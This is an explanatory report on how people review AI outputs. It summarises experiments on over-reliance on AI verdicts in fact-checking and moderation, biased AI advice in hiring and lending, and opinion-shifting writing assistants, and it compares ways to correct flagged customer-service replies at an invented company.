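A better comparison of the screens comes from a round in which ten separate groups of raters each used a different version. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the versions.

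| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other two figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. Search results and evidence helped raters when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters over-rely on it so much that their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with no assistance.

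A verdict shown with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. Another group saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict, and did no better than unassisted raters. This group had twice as much text to read as any other and may have ignored it.

Raters over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdict even though the screens warned them in several places that the AI could mislead them. The over-reliance persisted in a separate test in which the researchers doubled the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% of their answers right. Every form of assistance also made raters slower.

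In a later round, with more practised raters, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, and the fullest display, which added a confidence score to the reasoning and verdict, lowered it to 70.0%. A company that tests a screen on new recruits should therefore test it again once they have experience.

### Checking an answer that is already on the screen

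The evidence display in those experiments hid the AI's conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew the AI's conclusion while checking it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The researchers ran two experiments with two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew the AI was usually right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

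A longer version of the paper by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describes the first experiment in full. Each of 192 people answered four questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. About 55% of these first answers were correct. Half of the participants then read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. All of them questioned a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and answered again. Final accuracy was 73% in the group that read the arguments and 69% in the other. Neither group did better than someone who always accepted the chatbot's answer.

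In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate on the questions the chatbot got wrong, but they did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Talking to the chatbot also helped some people catch its errors. In 40 of the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the chatbot had initially been wrong, the person drew out a contradiction, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both.

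The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one they made their own estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and made a final estimate. Half of them also received six AI-written questions to guide their research. The group with these questions got 73% of the answers right, and the group without them got 74%.

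In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. Some said they had found nothing to contradict it. Poor guidance contributed to this. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested would help a non-expert find the right answer.

These participants were lay people researching specialist questions, and reviewers may find it easier to recognise an insult than an error in contract law. Only ten people did the research without AI assistance, too few to show how much the AI's answer influenced the others. Still, together with the Google DeepMind results, the experiment suggests that reviewers use evidence better when they don't yet know the AI's conclusion.

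Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to accept an AI's verdicts on eight claims or do more research. Everyone saw the verdict and the AI's certainty, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. They reported using the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions. In earlier research that offered links to sources instead, people clicked at least one only 22% to 28% of the time.

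Participants seem to have relied partly on written explanations instead of checking all the evidence. Among those without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. The explanations did not significantly change how often people followed the AI. They followed it 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Every group had access to evidence, so we can't tell from this study whether the evidence reduced over-reliance.

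### What carries over to bias and toxicity

Some questions about a biased reply have factual answers. The conversation shows whether the customer mentioned trouble with the app, and company records show whether younger customers with the same problem were also sent a paper form. Background knowledge can also help, and *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) proposes using language models to explain the cultural context of hate speech to moderators. But a reviewer who doesn't know the culture may be unable to tell when an explanation is wrong.

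Reviewers can't settle whether a reply is condescending by searching for evidence. The closest they have to evidence is the policy clause and past decisions on similar replies, which record what the company has decided to forbid. The company therefore shouldn't expect the six-percentage-point gain that fact-checkers got from seeing evidence. It should still expect showing a verdict to be risky here, because suggestions also strongly influence subjective judgements.

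Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested whether seeing GPT-4's suggestions changes the labels people choose. The 410 participants labelled quotes from community discussions by theme, such as mistrust of vaccines. A majority of five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could. The influence was strongest when the screen had already highlighted the suggested labels. All five annotators then chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions.

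Over-reliance explains only part of this, since these labels have no certain right answer and a suggestion may point out a theme that people had missed. But the annotators saved no time, and their labels became a poor test of the model. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. A company will likewise overestimate its detector's accuracy if it tests the detector against verdicts from reviewers who have seen the detector's score.

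### Clauses, highlights and competing arguments

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They had 25 professional Snapchat moderators judge 2,400 posts each. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw tags on the relevant words, which marked the target, the protected characteristic and the type of abuse.

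Showing moderators the policy rule made no difference to their speed, and 80% said they looked at it only when in doubt. Showing them the tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4%, and 84% preferred having them. Neither display changed accuracy. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* suggests that software that picks out the relevant clause can make complex rules easier to apply. This may help new reviewers most, because experienced ones know the rules by heart.

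The tags may work less well at the invented company. In the experiment, 90% of the posts were violations and 80% had correct explanations. The explanations came from a dataset that people had annotated and the researchers had improved. The company's flags are far less reliable, and guard models are poor at finding the passages that justify a verdict. Highlights might also lead a reviewer to skim the rest of a reply and miss a polite stereotype. Accuracy was better with keyword highlighting in Google's trial, but the trial did not use random assignment.

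Experience may give some protection against bad advice. The Snapchat moderators' accuracy did not change significantly even when hateful posts came with wrong explanations. In contrast, Calabrese and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations could change annotators' minds about whether a post was hate speech. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested several displays for tutoring decisions. When shown only the AI's label, tutors were still wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 75.5% for online workers.

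Showing arguments for several verdicts may work better than recommending one. For *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on a mock social network. The posts included hate speech, banned symbols and drug sales, and participants had to choose which law each one broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a reason, another saw arguments for and against several laws, and a third had no AI help. Each person with AI help received good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

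When the advice was bad, 74% of people who saw competing arguments chose the right law, compared with 46% of those who saw a single suggestion. The wrong law had come with the stronger arguments, yet most people still rejected it. When the advice was good, the single suggestion did slightly better, at 86.7% against 82.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Which display produces more correct answers therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is p, the two displays do equally well when:

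0.867p + 0.46(1 − p) = 0.82p + 0.74(1 − p)

This gives p ≈ 0.86. That figure is uncertain, but only 18% of the detector's flags at the invented company are correct, which is a strong reason not to present them as recommendations. Routing by confidence makes the same problem more likely because it sends people the cases where the AI is least reliable.

The competing arguments did not improve people's written reasons for their reports, and people took longer to decide when using them. When the advice was good, the median decision took 236 seconds with competing arguments and 204 with a single suggestion. An extra 32 seconds on each of the company's 2,440 daily reviews would add almost 22 hours of work a day, so the company might reserve the arguments for difficult or serious cases.

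### Asking for the reviewer's verdict first

Asking for the reviewer's own verdict before showing the AI's suggestion can also limit the suggestion's influence. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes the usual sequence in experiments, in which a person answers, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Comparing the two answers shows how far the advice moved the person. If the company kept both verdicts, it could count how often reviewers abandoned a correct first verdict.

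*Thinking Twice* (2026) compared three groups, with 130 people in total. Those who made their own attempt before using an AI did better than those who had the AI from the start and those who had no AI. They also sent the AI more prompts, which suggests that the first attempt made them engage with it more. Participants in both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments also gave their own estimates first, but those in the second still became more confident in wrong answers. Neither experiment included a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped, though not enough to prevent that rise in confidence.

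A first verdict can also make people stick to their own mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after the analysis accounted for whether each answer was right. The study had only 27 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that committing to an answer caused this, but it suggests that a confident reviewer may reject good advice along with bad.

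Reviewers may also dislike the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research on designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. In that research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome.

### Comparing the display choices

The company's screen could first show the reply, the full conversation and any relevant customer records, with the policy clause one click away. The reviewer would then record a verdict before seeing the detector's score. If a separate guard model's verdict differed, the screen would show arguments for both verdicts and let the reviewer reconsider. This slower display would appear only in disputed cases. The parts of this design come from different studies, so the company should compare it with a plain screen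 on its own replies before adopting it.

| Display | What it helps with | What it risks | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Applying exceptions, such as quotation | More reading | Moderate: Google's researchers could not settle about 10% of disputed comments without more context |
| Policy clause | Doubtful cases and new reviewers | Experienced reviewers may ignore it | Moderate: no effect on the speed or accuracy of 25 professionals |
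| Highlighted words | Slightly faster decisions | Missing problems elsewhere in the text | Moderate for speed, with mostly correct tags; weak for accuracy |
| Score or verdict | Cases where the AI is right | Over-reliance when it is wrong | Strong in other tasks; limited for toxicity |
| Verdict with reasons | Larger gains when the AI is right | Larger losses when it is wrong, and less reading of evidence | Strong for fact-checking; limited for hate speech |
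| Evidence without a verdict | Questions with factual answers | More time, and little benefit to practised reviewers | Moderate for fact-checking; untested for tone or stereotypes |
| Arguments for several verdicts | Resisting bad advice | More time, and reviewers may ignore long text | Moderate: a clear gain in reporting illegal posts, mixed results elsewhere |
| Reviewer's verdict first | Independent judgement and measuring over-reliance | Frustration, and sticking to a first mistake | Moderate in other tasks; did not prevent confirmation bias |
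| Other reviewers' opinions | Spotting contested cases | Copying instead of judging | Weak: inferred from the effect of AI suggestions |

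## Whether people correct a biased system

The company's review screen hides the detector's score at first because people often follow a machine's judgment even when it is wrong. Biased advice can be harder to resist than an ordinary error, since each individual suggestion may look reasonable. The main experiments on whether people correct this kind of bias were about hiring, lending and opinion writing, so they are only indirect evidence of how people review replies to customers.

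### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job candidates to interview. Each scenario had a job description and five résumés, and participants had four minutes to pick three candidates. Two candidates were White men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which helped to disguise the study's purpose and identify inattentive participants. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, and the researchers used ratings from 40 other people to pick the most evenly matched ones. Names and affiliations, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, indicated race. The 16 occupations, half well paid and half poorly paid, ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

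Each person did one scenario without advice, then one each with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The researchers simulated this advice instead of using a live AI system. For moderate bias, they either copied or reversed the rates at which three language models had favoured White candidates in a separate test. Severe bias meant recommending both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

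Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often two of the three were White, estimated from 1,526 scenarios.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | People's choices, well-paid jobs | People's choices, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias, as in real models | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
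| Moderate bias, reversed | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% | 14% |

Choices made without advice did not differ significantly from those made with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly, and they resisted severe bias only slightly.

The 90% is easy to misread. It is the share of scenarios in which the favoured group got two of the three places, not its share of all places. The effect on an individual candidate is easier to judge from his chance of an interview. With severe advice in favour of White candidates for well-paid jobs, the chances were:

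- each White candidate: (1 + 0.904) / 2 ≈ 95%
- each of the other two qualified candidates: (2 − 0.904) / 2 ≈ 55%

Without advice, both figures were about 75%. The disfavoured candidates' rate is 58% of the favoured candidates', far below the 80% that the four-fifths rule requires. The rates under moderate bias, about 88% and 63%, would also break the rule.

A low opinion of the advice did little to protect people from its bias. Participants who called the advice poor were still much less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it was severely biased against them. Those who called the advice unimportant resisted severe bias when it matched common stereotypes about race and status, but not when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias matching the stereotypes was more obvious, but this explanation is tentative because this part of the analysis was exploratory.

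### What the hiring experiment leaves open

The candidates were equally qualified, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker one. Letting a recommendation break a tie may be sensible, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the same people would have accepted a weaker candidate over a stronger one. But an employer with many similar applicants, or a company with many borderline requests for a credit, could still discriminate on a large scale through tie-breaks without making any single choice that looks wrong.

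Participants also had little chance to detect a pattern, because they saw each level of bias only once. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether people follow biased advice than of whether they would recognise a biased system over time. A reviewer who sees hundreds of suggestions might become suspicious, or might stop thinking about them.

The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants worked quickly for a flat fee, and nobody got or lost a job. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, says in the University of Washington's account of it that real hiring data is almost impossible to obtain. The moderate bias came from models that are now old, and the newer models in the audits described earlier often showed smaller gaps or favoured other groups. But the researchers discarded the 15% of scenarios in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, so carelessness of that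 kind can't explain the result.

### Professionals who knew that the advice could discriminate

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre avoids some of these weaknesses. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). The participants' choices affected their own pay and the pay of other real people.

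The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train prediction software, which was not a language model. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

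Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, using the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Hiring professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done more sums, and banking professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more. Users of the generic AI learned beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it just as readily as others followed the fair AI.

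Neither group followed the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence was still enough to change gender preferences. Participants favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality.

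The professionals rejected a lot of the advice, but a company would have been wrong to count these overrides as evidence of good oversight, because rejecting advice doesn't necessarily correct bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and participants' own preferences influenced their choices as much with an AI as without one.

The payment scheme may have discouraged correction. The generic AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 92% versus 85%), and participants lost no money for discriminating. But money can't fully explain the result, since most participants would have earned more by following either AI completely.

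Interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants suggest other reasons. They saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A reviewer who believes that the company wants to save money on credits might likewise let an unfair refusal stand. The participants trusted AI more to analyse data than to judge an applicant's softer qualities, which they thought they judged better themselves. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

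### Writing with an assistant that leans to one side

Someone who edits a draft can absorb a bias without seeing a recommendation. Research on this starts with an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, and the others saw suggestions from an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

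The positive assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would praise social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness explained only part of this effect. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The effect was about half as large among people who spent four to six minutes on their posts as among those who took less than 160 seconds, but still significant. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

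Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's views found its suggestions unbalanced, and only 30% of those who disagreed with it did. Those who disagreed accepted fewer suggestions, so they resisted somewhat. A team of like-minded reviewers could be especially poor at spotting a bias they share.

Later experiments found a similar effect on other subjects. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Biased suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of them. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In a second experiment, with 1,097 people and topics such as the death penalty, the researchers measured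 opinions weeks beforehand and again found a shift towards the assistant's side. Most users considered the assistant reasonable and balanced. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the change may not last.

To study how this influence works, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, interviewed 19 people as they watched replays of their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Many writers saw suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, so they turned to judging the suggestions and developed the ones they liked. Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the assistant had raised it, even after the analysis accounted for text the writer had directly accepted. The writers still felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

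A reviewer who edits a complete draft has even less chance to form an independent view first. However, these experiments deliberately used one-sided assistants and asked for personal opinions. An editor can check a customer-service reply against the company policy it has to follow.

Ordinary assistants can also change what a text means. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that AI tools nudged social media posts towards one side of a debate even when told to preserve the posts' meaning.

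### Whether warnings and bias training help

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants before they wrote that the system might be biased, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion. A debriefing also had little effect in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment on choosing books. It lowered the share of people who kept the book they had chosen by at most 5.2 percentage points in any group.

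Warnings worked better in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Participants imagined they were clinicians and classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI gave them advice that was systematically wrong in one direction. People followed less of the wrong advice when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked without its advice. Even with that warning, people who had the AI's help made more mistakes than people who had none.

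Much of the difference may depend on whether people could check the AI's output. Anyone could check the diagnosis by looking at the colours, but an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer to compare with the AI's suggestions. The professionals in Italy and Germany were warned too, but couldn't see which applicant had done better. If so, a warning will help reviewers catch an assistant that misapplies a clear refund rule, but will help much less with one that is slightly cool towards some customers.

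The evidence for bias training is weaker. Wilson and colleagues also tested the effect of taking an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures linked to high or low status. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates, instead of afterwards, were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, such as Black men for well-paid jobs.

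That figure describes a trend: the order of the tasks had a significant overall effect that depended on the job's status, but no individual comparison was significant. The effect also did not clearly depend on what the AI had recommended, so the test may have changed people's choices in general without making them better at resisting biased advice. If the advice already favoured Black candidates for a well-paid job, the same change would increase the imbalance. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions either. The company could reasonably try such training but has no good reason to rely on it.

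### When people do push back

People reject some of what a biased system recommends. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer only about 33% of the time. Committing to an answer first probably helped them keep it. Even so, working with the AI made their own judgements more biased.

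People also seem to rely less on biased recommendations when they notice the bias. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach that found this among 260 people choosing between German and Turkish candidates with advice that favoured one group. The finding fits the slight resistance to severe bias in the American experiment. It also suggests that people will correct the most obvious bias first and let through the moderate bias that a system in use is more likely to have.

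### Recruiters who feel in control

Experiments last minutes or hours, so interviews with people who work with AI every day are also useful. Between September and December 2025, Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 people involved in recruiting in the United States for *Resume-ing Control* (2026). Most insisted that they made the decisions themselves.

Their descriptions of the work were less reassuring. One recruiter said his team used no AI for real hiring decisions, but AI transcribed the team's conversations with hiring managers and turned them into interview questions and scoring guides that needed little further work. Another let software screen applicants and saw no need to check the ones it rejected. An AI agent approved 15% of a third recruiter's applicants, and she moved them to interview "almost blindly", yet she still felt in control because she was responsible for the result.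 Several used AI summaries of interviews, and one of them said people very rarely went back to the transcript.

Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" because it shapes the criteria and information before anyone makes a decision. A recruiter can choose freely among five candidates without having any influence over how those five were selected. The company's reviewers are in a similar position if a model has drafted the policy, selected the replies to review and summarised the customer's messages.

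An experiment with data analysts suggests how strongly an AI agent's early advice can influence a decision. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, had 50 practitioners analyse data with an agent and then recommend whether to continue a policy. For each of four technical choices, the researchers randomly decided which of two defensible options the agent would argue for. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. The final recommendation the agent favoured had a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But the options it favoured in the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

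The recruiters also described benefits. One executive had not wanted to hire an applicant whom a colleague already knew, but reconsidered when ChatGPT shortlisted her and she did well on a practical task. Other recruiters responded to the large number of AI-polished applications by relying more on instinct and "culture fit", which can bring back human bias. The researchers also saw signs that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills they would need to question the AI.

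These interviews show that a reviewer's feeling of control is poor evidence of actual control. They can't show how often AI changed a hiring decision or made one discriminatory. The researchers contacted 560 people through LinkedIn to find 19 of the participants, and all the participants described their own work from memory.

### Why individual overrides leave a gap

Even a conscientious reviewer may be unable to correct a small bias one case at a time. In the earlier paired test, the company's assistant offered a credit to 49% of men and 46% of women with the same complaints. Suppose a reviewer now checks every draft, ignores the assistant's suggestion in one case out of five, and treats men and women alike in those cases. The gap shrinks only in proportion:

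remaining gap = 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 percentage points

To close the gap, the reviewer would have to offer a credit to about 24 more women in every 1,000, but the reviewer can't tell from their conversations which women would have been offered one under a man's name.

The company can do more by correcting the assistant, because people follow fair advice as well as biased advice. The American participants' choices were roughly even when the recommendations were neutral, and the fair AI removed the gender gap among the European professionals. The company can also give its reviewers a definite rule, such as a credit for any parcel more than five days late. A reviewer could then check each suggestion against the delivery record, much as the participants in the tissue experiment could check the colour of the cells.

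## Correcting a flagged text

Changing the assistant helps future customers, but the reviewer still has to deal with the draft on the screen. The options range from blocking the reply, which takes one click, to changing the system so the fault stops recurring, which can take weeks.

### Choosing a remedy

Blocking suits a reply that no rewording could repair, such as one that demeans a group throughout or refuses a refund because of the customer's age. It removes all of the harmful text but leaves the customer without an answer. Someone then has to take over the case, because a stock apology would still leave an unfairly refused customer without a refund.

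If only one sentence of a reply is wrong, editing by hand is usually best, because the reviewer knows exactly what changed and needs to check only that. When the fault runs through the whole text, as in a long letter that is cool in tone throughout, it may be quicker to ask the model for a new draft with an instruction that names the fault. Without that instruction, the new draft might or might not fix the fault, because outputs vary from run to run. A new draft can also change details that were correct, so the reviewer has to reread all of it.

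In an automatic rewrite, a second model proposes a softened version and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. This could save time when there are many similar, minor faults, though people who start from a model's text tend to adopt its slant. Changing the system is the right remedy when the same fault keeps recurring or when the problem is unequal treatment.

### One sentence corrected four ways

Suppose the draft contains the sentence "At your age the app may be confusing, so I've posted you a paper form", but the customer never mentioned trouble with the app. The corrections below are invented examples of typical results.

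| Correction | Result | Remaining harm | Changed meaning | Needless blandness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit by hand | "I've posted you a paper form, or you can use the app if you prefer." | None in the wording | Adds the app as an option | No |
| New draft, with an instruction not to mention age | "Some people struggle with the app, so please ring us and we'll fill in the form for you." | Still implies that she would struggle | Drops the posted form and promises a service that may not exist | No |
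| Automatic rewrite of the words "At your age" | "The app may be confusing, so I've posted you a paper form." | Still implies that she would struggle | Very little | No |
| Automatic rewrite of the whole sentence | "We want every customer to have a convenient way to send us their details." | None | No longer tells her that a form is on its way | Yes |

The hand edit is the best of the four, but it could hide a larger problem. If the assistant posts paper forms only to older customers, deleting "At your age" removes the evidence and leaves the unequal treatment in place. The reviewer should therefore save the original sentence, and the company can run a paired test that changes only the customer's age.

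### Narrow and broad rewrites compared

The two automatic rewrites fail in opposite ways. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) tested which kind people prefer, using 60 harmful English texts. Half came from HateXplain, and Park compiled the rest by hand. A small model, Qwen2.5 7B, rewrote each text twice, once with a list of the harmful words and an instruction to rewrite only those (guided), and once with freedom to rewrite the whole text (unguided). 31 people compared every pair without knowing which version was which, giving 1,860 judgements. The table shows which version got more votes for each text.

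| Texts | Unguided rewrite preferred | Guided rewrite preferred | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 "strong" texts | 13 | 14 | 3 |
| 30 "mild" texts | 26 | 1 | 3 |
| All 60 | 39 | 15 | 6 |

People who chose an unguided rewrite most often said that the other version left too much harm (36%) or that their choice reduced toxicity more effectively (29%). Those who chose a guided rewrite mostly said that the other version changed too much (42%) or that their choice kept the meaning better (27%).

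Rewrites of three texts failed in different ways. The first text called someone a "waste of space" and included an obscenity. The guided rewrite deleted the obscenity but kept the insult, and 25 of the 31 judges preferred the unguided "You don't seem to be contributing much right now." The second text accused someone of being a liar and a fraud. The unguided rewrite turned the accusation into an offer to clear up a misunderstanding, and 23 judges preferred the guided version, which still questioned the person's honesty. In the third, the guided rewrite changed "That was a dumb comment" to "That was a thoughtful comment", which kept nearly all the words but reversed the criticism.

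The gap between strong and mild texts is large, but it doesn't justify always giving mild texts a broad rewrite. No one else checked Park's strong and mild labels, and the two sets of instructions differed in more than the list of harmful words. The guided version also had the advantage of ready-made lists, which came from human annotators for the HateXplain texts. The company would have to rely on a guard model instead.

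GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were also poor judges of the rewrites. Both compared the same pairs and preferred the unguided rewrites overall, as people did. But on individual texts with a clear winner, their agreement with people was close to chance, with Cohen's kappa of about 0.07 and −0.12. Both models are old, so newer ones may do better, but the company should check a model's choices against its reviewers' before letting it choose between rewrites.

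### How people judge softened replies

Candello and colleagues' study of rewritten chatbot replies is closer to the company's case. Its 57 participants first rated the rewrites without seeing the originals, then compared the two side by side. They preferred the rewrite in 66.8% of 684 choices. The share was 88% for fairness, 66% for removing harm, 63% for relevance and 51% for preserving the original meaning, which is no better than chance.

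Each criterion had only three examples, and the results varied widely between examples. On removing harm, 98% favoured the rewrite of a reply about moral values, but only 9% favoured the rewrite of one about patriotism. The averages are therefore a weak guide to how people would judge other rewrites.

A rewrite can also be fairer than the original but still not be a usable answer. In one of the fairness examples, a writer asked whether clothes might affect how readers received their work. The original reply said readers would certainly judge a badly dressed author. The rewrite was a rambling, ungrammatical sentence about creativity and fashion magazines. In interviews, participants complained about rewrites that avoided the question, such as a safe answer about Harvard and Stanford that didn't say which was more prestigious. Some preferred the flawed original in such cases, and many wanted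 the model to change only the harmful part.

That wish seems to conflict with Park's result, but the right size of edit depends on where the harm is. A slur in an otherwise useful answer may need only a narrow edit. In "At your age the app may be confusing", the harm is the assumption that the customer can't cope, which remains even if "At your age" is deleted. A reviewer can check for this by asking what the sentence still implies without the marked words.

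Participants gave the rewrites lower scores after seeing the originals. The comparison may have made them more critical, but everyone rated the rewrites alone first, so rating the same text twice could explain part of the drop. Showing both versions is still sensible, because a reviewer who sees only a fluent rewrite can't tell that it no longer matches what was posted.

### Correcting text together

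Some corrections need more than one person. A reviewer who can fix the tone of a reply may not know whether the company still accepts paper forms. Shared editors let a colleague comment on the passage or suggest a change that takes effect only when someone accepts it.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek, 2025) extended this design to AI. In its editor, an AI agent puts its suggestion in a comment and can't change the document directly. A person can compare the suggestion with the original, add it to the text or replace the original with it, edit the result and click "Approve". A log shows when each agent ran a task, which passages it selected and what reasons it gave.

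Thirty people in fourteen teams used the editor for a week on their own writing projects. Agents added 376 comments while running tasks across whole documents, but people accepted only 16 suggestions from these comments, compared with 136 suggestions that answered a person's comment. Some users felt overwhelmed by so many unrequested comments and ignored them. This is a reason for the company to let reviewers ask for help with a passage rather than have an agent comment on everything. Seven of the 30 participants also said they did not feel in control of the text.

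An "Approve" button doesn't guarantee a second opinion. In 88 of the 136 cases, the person who accepted the suggestion had also requested it. To ensure a second opinion in serious cases, the company would have to require a different approver, which could cause delays. On average, people accepted suggestions they had requested themselves after two minutes and those a teammate had requested after an hour, although a few very long waits raised the hour average.

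An ordinary edit history shows who changed a text and when, but not always which words came from a model. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an editor that records typed, pasted and AI-inserted text separately and can replay the whole session. A digital signature lets readers check whether anyone has altered key parts of the record. The researchers compared the editor with seven other products, based on public documentation. All seven offered replay, but only those from Turnitin and Grammarly also logged AI assistance.

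In a survey, 30 people who inspected such records gave them 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trustworthiness. Thirty writers gave a lower average of 3.73 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety. Some felt uneasy about the detailed recording, and reviewers might too. The record also doesn't show when someone retypes text from an outside chatbot, because the editor logs it as typed. If a sentence is unchanged, the company can't tell whether the reviewer approved it or never read it.

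### How one correction reaches every reply

A company can use saved corrections to change the system in several ways. The quickest is to add a line to the assistant's instructions, such as "Don't assume that a customer finds technology difficult because of her age." The company can also give the detector the original sentence as an example of a violation and the corrected one as an example of acceptable text. This works only if reviewers record why they made each change. Otherwise, when a reviewer changes "Hi" to "Dear" out of personal preference, the detector will learn that "Hi" breaks the policy.

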